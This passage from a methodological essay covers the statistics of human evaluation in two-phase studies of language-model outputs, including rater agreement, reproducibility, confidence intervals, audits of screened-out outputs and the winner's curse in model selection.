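AC1 = (0.933 − 0.064) / (1 − 0.064) = 0.93.

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that chance-corrected measures differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement. It also describes Randolph's kappa, which assumes that every answer is equally likely. Chance agreement would then be 0.5, and kappa would be 0.87.

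The most important fact is that the raters never agreed on a failure, which none of these figures shows. If the screening is meant to find bad outputs, there is no evidence that these raters can do it consistently, though so few failures are also weak evidence that they can't. The clearest way to report the results is to give the four counts, from which readers can calculate any measure of agreement: both raters passed 28 outputs, both failed 0, only the first failed 1, and only the second failed 1.

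High agreement also doesn't mean that the raters are right, since they can easily agree that a response has no errors when none of them has looked carefully. Hosking and colleagues reported an AC1 of 0.64 for factual errors and called it good. In their later experiment with a similar set-up, crowd workers found errors in 4.3% of ordinary responses, while the researchers found them in 20.3%.

### From ten raters to one

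Some reliability figures describe the average of several raters' scores, which is more reliable than a single rater's score. Han and colleagues reported such a figure for the average score from ten psychiatrists. They used the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between outputs that the raters agree on. For the cultural appropriateness of GPT-4o's replies, the correlation was 0.211, a level of reliability they called poor.

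The Spearman-Brown formula connects the reliability of one rater, r, to the reliability of an average of k raters, R:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Solving for r gives

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

and with ten psychiatrists

r = 0.211 / (10 − 9 × 0.211) = 0.211 / 8.101 = 0.026, or about 0.03.

A single psychiatrist's score was therefore almost useless for predicting which of GPT-4o's replies the others would consider more culturally appropriate. Reaching 0.75, which Han and colleagues count as excellent, would require averaging the scores of about 112 psychiatrists.

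The table gives the published figures for two of the four models and the value they imply for one psychiatrist.

| Criterion | GPT-4o, ten raters | GPT-4o, one rater | A.X 4.0 Light, ten raters | A.X 4.0 Light, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualization | 0.560 | 0.11 | 0.642 | 0.15 |
| Supportiveness | 0.386 | 0.06 | 0.573 | 0.12 |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.211 | 0.03 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
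| Safety | 0.452 | 0.08 | 0.586 | 0.12 |

The highest reliability for any of the four models was 0.704, for the individualization of EXAONE 3.5's replies. Han and colleagues called that good, but it is the reliability of ten psychiatrists' averaged scores and implies only 0.19 for one psychiatrist. Many two-phase studies use only one or two raters, so they can't assume that their scores are as reliable as an average of ten.

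### Why similar outputs lower the figures

Reliability can be low because the outputs were alike, even if the raters disagreed no more than usual. If every reply is about equally good, small random differences between raters account for most of the variation in scores.

Han and colleagues suggested that GPT-4o sometimes followed Korean norms and sometimes Western ones, so that psychiatrists who paid attention to different aspects reached different verdicts. A rough check is to split the published standard deviations into two parts, assuming that they cover all 500 ratings of each model. The differences between replies that the psychiatrists agreed on had a standard deviation of about 0.13 points for GPT-4o and 0.27 for A.X 4.0 Light. The remaining variation, mostly differences between psychiatrists, had a standard deviation of about 0.78 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for A.X 4.0 Light.

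The psychiatrists therefore disagreed only slightly more about GPT-4o's replies than about A.X 4.0 Light's. If GPT-4o's replies had differed from each other as much as A.X 4.0 Light's did, the averaged reliability would have been about 0.54 instead of 0.211, even with the extra disagreement. The published figures don't show why the psychiatrists agreed on so few differences among GPT-4o's replies. The replies may have been equally appropriate, or the psychiatrists may have had opposite views about which ones were better.

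Low reliability of this kind is a serious problem for choosing the best single reply. It matters less for comparing two models' averages, because each average covers 50 replies and the same ten psychiatrists judged both models. Output-level screening removes the worst outputs, so the rest are more alike and reliability can fall in the same way, even if the raters are just as careful as before.

### When disagreement is informative

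Agreement measures assume that each output has one correct score, which is reasonable for some questions but not others. According to Elangovan and colleagues, raters should rarely differ on whether one sentence follows from another, but will naturally differ on how readable a text is. They argue that variation in the second case can be "a feature rather than a bug".

If half the raters give a comment 1 for feedback quality and half give it 5, the average is the same as if everyone gave it 3. The split may mean that the comment would help a beginner and annoy a professional, that the rubric is vague, or that some raters missed a paragraph. A short written reason for each extreme score usually shows which. Reading behaviour can also help, since de Langis and colleagues found more disagreement among people who had gone back and forth between the two responses, probably because they were undecided.

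Disagreement between people can also make a model judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues used a dataset in which five people judged each pair of sentences. Alpha among the people was 0.70, and alpha between the majority answer and a Claude 3 Sonnet judge was 0.72, so the judge seemed to match people as well as they matched each other. But on the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, the judge's alpha was only 0.83, while a judge that reproduced the majority view would have had an alpha close to 1. A researcher testing a model judge for the first phase should look separately at the outputs on which people agree.

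### Whether evaluations repeat

Repeating the whole evaluation is a more demanding test. Khashabi and colleagues did this on three weekdays, each time having three crowd workers judge the same model's answers to 360 questions. The scores were broadly stable from day to day. Yes-or-no judgements and five-point ratings worked about equally well, although averages of the five-point ratings varied slightly less.

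The choice that mattered most was how to spread the ratings. For a fixed number of ratings, one rating on each of many outputs gave a steadier average than three ratings on each of a third as many. The reason is clear from the approximate variance of a model's average score,

b/n + e/(n × m)

where n is the number of outputs, m the number of raters for each, b the variance in quality between outputs, and e the variance due to raters. With 90 ratings in all, the second term is e/90 either way, but the first is b/90 for 90 outputs and b/30 for 30. A study that needs both a precise average and a measure of agreement can have one person rate most outputs and two people rate a random subset. This reduces random error only, and does nothing about mistakes that most raters share.

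Those repetitions used the same team, software and instructions. Repeating another team's work is much harder. In 2023, Anya Belz and others reported on their search for human evaluations to repeat in ReproHum, a multi-laboratory project. Even after they contacted the original researchers, only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and had enough information available. They had to change their plan, and decided to standardize each experiment before having it repeated twice.

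Since 2020, researchers have also run shared tasks, now called ReproNLP, in which different teams repeat published evaluations. By the fifth round, in 2024, the teams had found poor reproducibility and many problems with how researchers run evaluations. A failed reproduction doesn't show which result was wrong, because the original study, the repeat or both may have had too few raters.

Simple errors explain some of the trouble. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, found flaws in every experiment they had selected to repeat. In some cases, a coding error had loaded the wrong outputs. Other researchers had excluded participants or answers without a rule set in advance, or had published numbers that didn't match their data. The paper's recommendations include registering the plan beforehand, testing the code and running a pilot.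 These errors are particularly dangerous in the first phase of a two-phase study, because once a model has been eliminated, nobody will look at its outputs again and notice that the wrong file was loaded.

### Six methods on the same four models

A result may also depend on the rating method. Popp and colleagues compared six methods on texts by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Luminous Base. Four methods produced scores, and the other two collected spoken and written comments. They chose one of each model's best texts and one of its worst, and assigned five people to each scoring method.

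The table shows the average time each person took. It also gives the researchers' estimates of how many people a proper comparison of the four models would need and how much it would cost.

| Method | Minutes | Raters needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on a five-point scale | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Choosing the best and worst of four | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
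| Comparing every pair | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

GPT-4 came first and Mistral last under all four methods. Llama came second under three of them, but Luminous was second in the paired comparisons. The paper says there is no correlation between the rankings from paired comparisons and those from choosing the best and worst. That seems to understate their agreement, because the overall orders it describes differ only in the middle two places, which would give a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.67.

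With five people per method, chance could explain the change in the middle of the ranking, and the researchers acknowledged that they had too few raters to compare the models meaningfully. GPT-4's steady lead also depended on how they chose the texts. Its two texts were usually in the middle of the eight, while the other models' best texts often beat both of them and their worst texts fell far below. Averaging one of each model's best texts with one of its worst rewards consistency, and a random sample of outputs might have produced a different order.

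The estimates of how many raters are needed are also uncertain because they use differences measured with five people. They still suggest that yes-or-no questions, which suit a quick screening, may need many more raters than a five-point scale to separate models of similar quality. If the study is right about the general pattern, a rough first phase can safely remove a model that is clearly the worst, but the choice between two middling models may depend on the method.

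Participants seldom used the written comment box without a reminder, but in conversation they explained their decisions and asked about instructions they hadn't understood. Nearly half had trouble deciding whether a text was "honest", partly because they thought honesty depended on the writer's intentions, a difficulty that would not have been visible from the scores alone.

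## What screening does to the results

A two-phase evaluation could mislead even with perfect raters, because the first phase usually relies on a small sample and the second covers only what the first selected. Researchers can estimate how much each of these affects the results, sometimes from the published counts alone.

### How much thirty outputs can show

In the game-idea study, 26 of DeepSeek's 30 replies (87%) covered all ten aspects. A different set of 30 ideas would probably have given a different figure, and a 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true pass rate.

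The usual interval for a pass rate p from n outputs is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It depends on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations with known pass rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For small samples they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

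(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The table compares the two formulas on results from the game-idea study.

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 of 30 (DeepSeek, completeness) | 75% to 99% | 70% to 95% |
| 30 of 30 (Qwen, completeness) | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 1 of 30 (Qwen, format) | −3% to 10% | 1% to 17% |

The usual formula gives a confidence interval of exactly 100% for a model that passes all thirty times, and an interval that extends below zero for a model that passes only once. The Wilson intervals avoid both problems but are still wide. DeepSeek might leave out an aspect in anywhere from one in twenty replies to nearly a third of them.

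It is better to compare two models prompt by prompt than to compare their separate confidence intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this because the same prompts tend to be hard for different models, so much of the luck in choosing prompts cancels out. For pass-fail results, researchers can use McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts that exactly one model passed and gives the probability that fair coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly.

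Qwen passed on completeness for every text and DeepSeek failed on four, so only those four texts separate the models. If each difference were equally likely to favor either model, all four would favor the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result doesn't show that Qwen is more complete, but it doesn't show that the models are equal either. Six differences in the same direction would have been enough. On format, DeepSeek passed for all thirty texts and Qwen failed for 29 of them, which gives a probability of about 4 in a billion. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses this calculation when fewer than 25 prompts separate the models, and an approximation otherwise.

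Readers can't always tell from totals whether two models differ significantly. DeepSeek had four incomplete replies and Llama had ten. The p-value is 0.03 if Llama also failed on all four of the texts DeepSeek failed on, but 0.18 if the two models failed on entirely different texts.

These calculations account only for chance variation in which prompts were sampled. They treat the prompts as a random sample of the ideas the tool will eventually receive, but texts written by GPT-4o are not a random sample of designers' notes.

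### Two versions of each idea

The intervals above are also too narrow, because the thirty texts are two versions of fifteen ideas, and a second version adds less information than a new idea would. With pairs like these, the effective number of texts is

30 / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between a model's results on the two versions. If ρ is 0.5, the thirty texts are worth twenty independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are worth fifteen, and the interval for DeepSeek's completeness widens to 62% to 96%.

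The effect can be much stronger in larger groups. One of Miller's examples is a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for the grouping raised the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. The standard error tripled on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) applies the same principle to computer-aided design, where several edits belong to one generated design and several designs to one template. Miller's adjustment needs many groups to work well. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, it still gave intervals that were too narrow when samples were small, while a Bayesian model of the groups did much better.

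A simple check is to count each idea once. If DeepSeek's four incomplete replies came from both versions of two ideas, only two ideas separate it from Qwen, and p rises from 0.125 to 0.5. DeepSeek did better on format for all fifteen ideas, so that difference remains clear (p = 0.00006).

### One reply to each prompt

A model that randomly samples its words can give both good and poor replies to the same prompt. A participant in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of people who write prompts, complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another.

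Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured the size of this variation. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, worded the request in ten ways, and collected 100 replies to each wording from each model. Differences between replies by the same model to the same wording accounted for 11% of the variation in originality and 34% of the variation in the number of ideas, and the second share is far too large to ignore. The study scored originality automatically and used prompts about only one object, so the shares for comments on game ideas could be quite different.

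Geheeb and colleagues collected only one reply to each text, so nobody can tell whether the idea determined if DeepSeek mainly summarized or mainly made suggestions. The same idea might have received the other kind of reply on a second try, in which case it makes sense for a designer to run the tool again.

Repeating prompts also makes an average more precise, up to a point. In Miller's analysis, the variance of a model's average score is

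(V + W/K) / n

where n is the number of prompts, K the number of replies to each, V the variance between prompts in the model's true average, and W the average variance between replies to the same prompt. More replies reduce only the second part. Miller works through a case in which the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, so that V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. A second reply to every prompt then reduces the variance by a third, and no number of replies can reduce it by more than two thirds.

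As with ratings, spreading the same effort over more prompts is better. In Miller's case, one reply to each of sixty prompts gives a variance of 0.0042, and two replies to each of thirty prompts give 0.0056. Repeats are mainly useful for measuring a model's consistency, and *Beyond the Singular* (2025) adds that they help to identify difficult prompts. For a small study, five replies to each of five prompts would be a reasonable addition.

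Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute. It removes most of the variation from the test, but users will still encounter that variation if the finished tool runs at a higher temperature. It can also make the average less certain. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with varying confidence. At temperature 0, its chance of answering each question correctly becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples.

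### Good outputs that the screening rejects

If raters give the detailed rating only to outputs that passed the screening, the researcher can estimate how many bad outputs got through but not how many good ones were rejected. To estimate that number too, the researcher can have raters give the detailed rating to an audit sample, a random selection of the rejects.

Suppose 120 of 200 outputs pass the screening, and raters then judge 90 of those to be good in the detailed rating. The 80 that fail would normally get no detailed rating. The researcher picks 20 of them at random, and raters find 8 good ones.

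| | Good | Not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, all rated | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Rejected, audited | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Rejected, estimated for all | 32 | 48 | 80 |

The audit found 8 good outputs, and each audited output represents four rejects, so the screening rejected about 4 × 8 = 32 good outputs. There were about 90 + 32 = 122 good outputs in all, and the screening kept 90/122, or 74%. Without scaling up the audit, the researcher would get 90/98, or 92%, which is much too high.

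The audit also showed that about 61% of the model's outputs were good by the detailed rubric, although only 45% passed both phases. Whether rejecting the other good outputs was a mistake depends on why they were rejected. If the finished tool can't display a reply without the right headings, rejecting a thoughtful reply that lacks them is correct. If the headings were only a sign of quality, the screening rejected useful replies. Raters should therefore record why each audited output failed.

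Statisticians have long used this kind of design, which they call two-phase sampling. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators* (2025) cites a 1938 paper by Jerzy Neyman for the idea of taking a cheap measurement of every unit and an expensive one of a subset. In the common version that Yang and Ding (2025) describe in *Two-phase rejective sampling and its asymptotic properties*, researchers sort the units into groups by the cheap measurement and then draw at random from every group. Most two-phase human evaluations instead take every unit that passed the first phase and none that failed.

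An audit of rejects closely resembles an early survey method. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed in 1946 to mail a questionnaire and then interview a sample of the people who hadn't replied. Without the interviews, the results would have represented only the kind of people who return questionnaires.

Medicine has the same problem when doctors mainly biopsy patients with positive scans. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which applies such designs to AI scoring with human checks, credits Begg and Greenes with showing in 1983 that an analysis has to allow for this selective checking. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains Begg and Greenes's correction. Researchers calculate the share of checked patients who have the disease, separately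 for positive and negative scans, and apply each share to the unchecked patients with the same scan result. The calculation for the 200 outputs above works the same way.

### How far to trust an audit

The correction assumes that patients with the same scan result were chosen for checking at random. Doctors seldom choose this way, but a researcher can easily draw a random sample from a list of rejected outputs. If she instead picks the rejects that look promising, she will overestimate how many good outputs the screen rejected.

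The same raters should also score both the audited rejects and the survivors, using the same rubric. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of a test for elbow fractures in which patients who tested positive were meant to get an X-ray, and those who tested negative a phone call about a week later. Some patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway, and a correction based on those patients showed that the test was worse at ruling out fractures than the original study had reported. Having experts rate the survivors and a model judge rate the rejects would cause the same problem.

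A small audit gives a rough estimate, but 20 outputs are enough to distinguish a serious loss from a trivial one. If 8 of the 20 are good, the Wilson interval runs from 22% to 61%, so the screening may have lost anywhere from 18 to 49 good outputs and kept 65% to 84% of all the good ones. Doubling the audit to 40 outputs, with the same share of good ones, would narrow the range kept to between 67% and 81%. At 15 minutes per detailed rating, the extra 20 outputs would take each rater 5 hours, which is a lot of time for a gain of a few percentage points.

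Audits are least reliable when each audited case represents many others and few audited cases turn out to be errors. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients, 400 of whom have a normal scan. Doctors biopsy only 40 of those 400, so each represents ten patients. If two of the 40 have cancer, the scan appears to catch 77% of cancers. If only one does, the figure is 87%. They also found a published study that reported catching 100% of cervical cancers after correction. That study had found no missed cases, and a single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%. A researcher whose audit finds no good outputs should report how many she checked, but not conclude that the screening makes no mistakes.

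When a model judge does the screening, people can rate a random sample from the whole range of its scores. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a design in which the judge scores every output and people score a subset. The simplest calculation adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on that subset to the judge's overall average. If the judge's average is 3.9 and people score the sampled outputs 0.5 lower than the judge does, the estimate is 3.4. This works even with a poor judge, because the researcher controls which outputs people read. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) advises starting with a simple human sample organized by the automatic scores, and using a more complicated method only if it improves the result enough to justify it.

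### Selection of the luckiest

Choosing the model with the highest pass rate also favours the luckiest one. Suppose three models have the same true pass rate, 80%, and each writes thirty outputs. One might have 22 outputs pass, another 24 and the third 27. Over many repetitions, each model's score would average 80%, but the highest of the three scores would average 86%. The extra six points come entirely from picking the highest score. With ten equal models, the winner would average more than 90%.

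Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on 14 rankings of language models. They split each test's tasks at random into two halves, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. Across 200 splits per test, the winner's first score was on average 2.38 percentage points too high. Scores based on all the tasks should be inflated by less, about 1.7 points, because chance affects scores less with twice as many tasks.

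The winner's score is inflated most on short tests with many close competitors. Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of the tasks, ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full test. The two largest corrections, 3.9 and 3.1 points, were for the two tests with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. In the example with three equal models, going from 30 outputs each to 120 would lower the winner's average from 86% to about 83%.

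Luck matters much less when one model is clearly ahead. On a test of telephone-support tasks where the leader scored 98.25%, well ahead of the others, the correction was only 0.18 points. Luck also didn't decide the choice of DeepSeek in the game-idea study, because equally good models could not plausibly have received format scores as far apart as 30 and 1. DeepSeek's true rate may still be a little below 100%.

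### Reusing the screened outputs

Geheeb and colleagues used thirty DeepSeek replies in choosing the model, then rated the same replies in depth. When a model wins the first phase partly by luck, reusing its outputs can carry that luck into the second phase. The size of this effect depends on how closely the two phases are related.

Suppose 75% of outputs that pass the screening are good, compared with 25% of those that fail, and the second phase reuses all of the winner's screening outputs. A model with a true pass rate of 80% produces good outputs 0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 25% = 65% of the time. If it won with a lucky pass rate of 86%, 68% of the reused outputs would be good. Half of the six-point excess in the pass rate therefore carries over to the second phase. None would carry over if the two phases were unrelated, and all of it would if they measured the same thing.

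A model may win the screening phase by luck, either because its replies happened to come out well or because the prompts happened to suit it. Generating new outputs from the same prompts corrects only for the first kind of luck, while using new prompts corrects for both.

If new prompts are hard to find, the researcher can split the ones she has, choosing the model on fifteen and reporting its results on the other fifteen. A single split wastes data, and its result depends on which prompts fall into which half. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address this by averaging scores over many splits. Their method is for researchers who try many prompts or settings and keep the best. They first freeze a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly split a set of test prompts that played no part in the search. In each split, one part determines how much weight each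 candidate gets, and the other provides the score. In a two-phase study, this works for the pass-fail results, which exist for every model, but not for detailed ratings that exist only for the winner.

### Why survivors differ less

Screening also weakens correlations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether replies that cover more aspects give better feedback, and looks only at the replies that passed. Nearly all of them cover nine or ten aspects, so coverage varies too little to show much of a relationship with feedback quality. If every reply that passed covers all ten, she can't calculate a correlation.

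When the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among the survivors is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation among all outputs, and u is the standard deviation of the screening score among the survivors divided by its standard deviation among all outputs. If r is 0.6 and screening reduces the spread to 60% of what it was, the correlation falls to 0.41. The researcher might decide that coverage hardly matters and drop it from the next screening, although it seems unimportant only because the screening has already removed the outputs with poor coverage.

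A lenient screening rule can even create a correlation between qualities that are unrelated in the full set of outputs. Suppose completeness and clarity are unrelated in a set of 100 outputs: 25 have both, 25 are only complete, 25 are only clear and 25 are neither. If an output needs just one of the two qualities to pass, 75 pass. Half of the complete outputs that pass are clear, but all of the incomplete ones are, because an incomplete output can pass only if it is clear. The correlation among the outputs that pass is −0.5, and a reader might conclude that making an output more complete makes it less clear.

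An audit sample corrects both problems if the researcher weights each audited output by the number of rejected outputs it represents. The average ratings of two models that passed the screening are still comparable, as long as the screening dropped only whole models and kept every output from the rest.

### What the remedies cost

In the essay example from the beginning, where a check takes 2 minutes and a detailed rating takes 15, screening cut each rater's work from 1,350 minutes to 630. The table shows what each precaution would add.

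| Precaution | What it guards against | Extra minutes per rater |
|---|---|---|
| A rule fixed in advance | Choosing the criterion that a favourite happens to win | 0 |
| Thirty fresh prompts for the winner | Luck carried over from the screening | 0 to 60 |
| Ten outputs from the runner-up | Having nothing to compare the winner with | 150 |
| All thirty outputs from the runner-up | The same, with a more precise comparison | 450 |
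| An audit of ten rejects, if the screening drops single outputs | Good outputs lost without anyone noticing | 150 |

Fixing the rule takes no rating time, so there is little excuse for skipping it, but it doesn't remove luck. If several models are equally good, a fixed rule still picks the luckiest. Using fresh prompts in the second phase adds little work, because raters have to read thirty outputs in that phase anyway. The researcher only has to write the prompts and, if she wants an unbiased pass rate, have raters spend 2 minutes per output on a new check. Without that check, she can't compare each output's screening result with its detailed rating.

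Rating outputs from the runner-up takes more of the raters' time than the other precautions, but it is the only one that tests whether the winner's comments are actually better. Ten outputs are too few to detect a small difference, but they would reveal a runner-up that loops and still gives much better advice. Each rater would work for 840 minutes with fresh prompts, a new check and ten outputs from the runner-up, which is 8.5 hours less than rating everything. An audit is most useful when the screening drops single outputs, or when the researcher plans to reuse the screening and needs to know how well it works.

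### When a usable model is enough

Geheeb and colleagues wanted a model for a prototype, and wrote that DeepSeek showed "sufficient capability to warrant practical exploration". They could argue that they didn't need the best model, and for a prototype many of the problems above are harmless. If three models are equally good, choosing the one that scored highest by chance affects only the accuracy of its reported score. If they are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one makes little difference. A mistake is serious only when a rejected model was much better, and even that is tolerable in a pilot with ten students.

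The small sample is also good enough for this purpose. If we take the thirty texts at face value, DeepSeek's replies probably follow the requested format at least 89% of the time and cover all ten aspects at least 70% of the time. A team that only needs something for students to try can accept those figures and start building, if it decided beforehand what counts as usable.

The reply is weaker on the quality of the comments, because the second phase had no minimum standard and produced no counts to compare with one. It also doesn't apply to claims that the winner's comments are better than the other models'. Supporting such a claim would require detailed ratings of at least one other model.
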